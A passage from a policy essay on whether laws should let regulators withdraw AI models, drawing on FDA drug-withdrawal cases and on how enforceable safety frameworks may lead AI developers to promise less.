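Neither drug returned on its original terms, so either the first approvals had been too broad or the dose had been wrong. Even so, the harm from a mistaken withdrawal is a good reason for the law to allow restrictions as well as removal, and to set a date for reviewing new evidence. A mistaken withdrawal should also do less harm with a hosted AI model, since a developer that has kept the weights can restore access in hours.

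Political misuse is a more serious worry. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the measure in March, finding that it looked like retaliation. An official with the power to withdraw any model on safety grounds could threaten a company in the same way, and the threat would be harder to challenge because much of the evidence might be secret.

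Regulators can also be too friendly with the companies they oversee. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, raised concerns about three of the 24 approvals it reviewed. It found that some meetings with one drug's maker were missing from the official file. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when its accelerated approval council must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation closed in May 2026 without being carried out.

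Procedure is the usual protection against both kinds of abuse. One official proposes withdrawal, another decides, the reasons are public, and a court can review them. These steps take time, as Makena showed, but skipping them can cause problems too. In July 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after patients had died of liver failure. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the agency, under new leadership, bypassed its normal process for proposing withdrawal. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and within about ten days the FDA let shipments resume for boys who could still walk. An AI law could allow an immediate suspension that expires after, say, 30 days unless an independent panel renews it.

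The objection most relevant to existing AI laws is that enforcement makes companies promise less. If the state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, the developer's lawyers will want a framework that is hard to break. There are signs of this already. In its compliance document for California and the EU, OpenAI promised only to reassess a model whose safety case had weakened. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for California, and less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it removed its general promise to pause. Anthropic gave other reasons for that change, and competition probably mattered more, so the timing is weak evidence.

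Losing some vague promises that nobody can enforce may do little harm, but losing ambitious ones that companies had intended to keep would be worse. A law can limit that loss by setting a minimum that every developer must meet, whatever its framework says, and by letting each developer mark which further promises it wants to be binding. It could also let a developer loosen a condition only for models released at least six months after the change.
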